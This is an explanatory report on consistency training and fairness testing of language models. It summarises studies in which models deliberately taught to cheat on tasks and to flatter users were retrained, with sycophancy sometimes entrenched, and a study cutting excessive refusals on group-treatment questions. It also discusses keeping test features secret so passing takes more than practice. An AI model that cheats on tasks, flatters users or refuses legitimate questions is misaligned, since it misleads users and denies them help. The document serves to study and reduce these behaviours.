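Training for consistency can strengthen a fault. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to models they had deliberately taught to misbehave. One method reduced cheating on tasks in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 percentage points, but it reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs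 and raised it by an average of 19 points. These models were already sycophantic without the cue, so training them to be consistent made them more reliably sycophantic. For models that had already had ordinary training to follow instructions, the average effect on sycophancy was close to zero.

One remedy is to train on relevant features too. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on questions where groups deserve the same treatment and questions where they don't, such as whether a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when it hires a director of religious education. The model's accuracy on the equal-treatment questions rose from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on the others stayed at about 65%. On 280 open-ended questions, appropriate answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5% and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%. The first stage of training also made some of the model's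 explanations more offensive, and a further round of training was needed to reduce this.

The Meta researchers had mixed results with a similar approach. They rewarded equal treatment only for pairs in the first class and trained on the second class for ordinary quality. Answers that should differ between groups stayed about as good as before. But after training with their main method, the model got fewer multiple-choice questions right when the correct answer required treating groups differently, and its yes/no decisions still differed by race and gender as much as they did after ordinary training.

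### Matching the rule to its purpose

The best rule depends on h, the harm from including one relevant feature divided by the harm from losing one irrelevant feature. With 40 features of each kind, full agreement is the best of the four plain voting rules only if h is above about 114. Requiring at least three of the four sources to agree is best when h is between about 3 and 114, requiring at least two is best between 0.09 and 3, and requiring only one is best below 0.09. Shared opinions don't change these limits, because a shared opinion gives the same result under every rule. The limits would change if the sources were more or less accurate than in the example.

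Public certification has a high h, because one unjustified failure could discredit the whole test. Requiring full agreement is therefore reasonable, perhaps allowing one silent source. One-way tests can recover some of the lost coverage, and the second report can cover the contested features. A test written for a court should also respect the law's veto.

For a developer looking for faults in its own model, h is probably below 1, since an engineer can often dismiss a false alarm after reading the two versions of the case. Two sources are then enough, or even one if missing a fault would do serious harm. Fluri and colleagues likewise suggest that testers could relax their strict constraints to find more possible faults, if people check the results.

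Training needs a strict list, because nobody reviews each wrong lesson that a model learns. It also needs cases where the answer should change, and a separate test afterwards. As a simple stand-in for training, Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to check each forecast against its opposite. Strong contradictions fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but forecasts became no more consistent across different wordings of the same question. A regulator should therefore keep some features and question formats secret from developers, so that passing takes more than practice on the published test.
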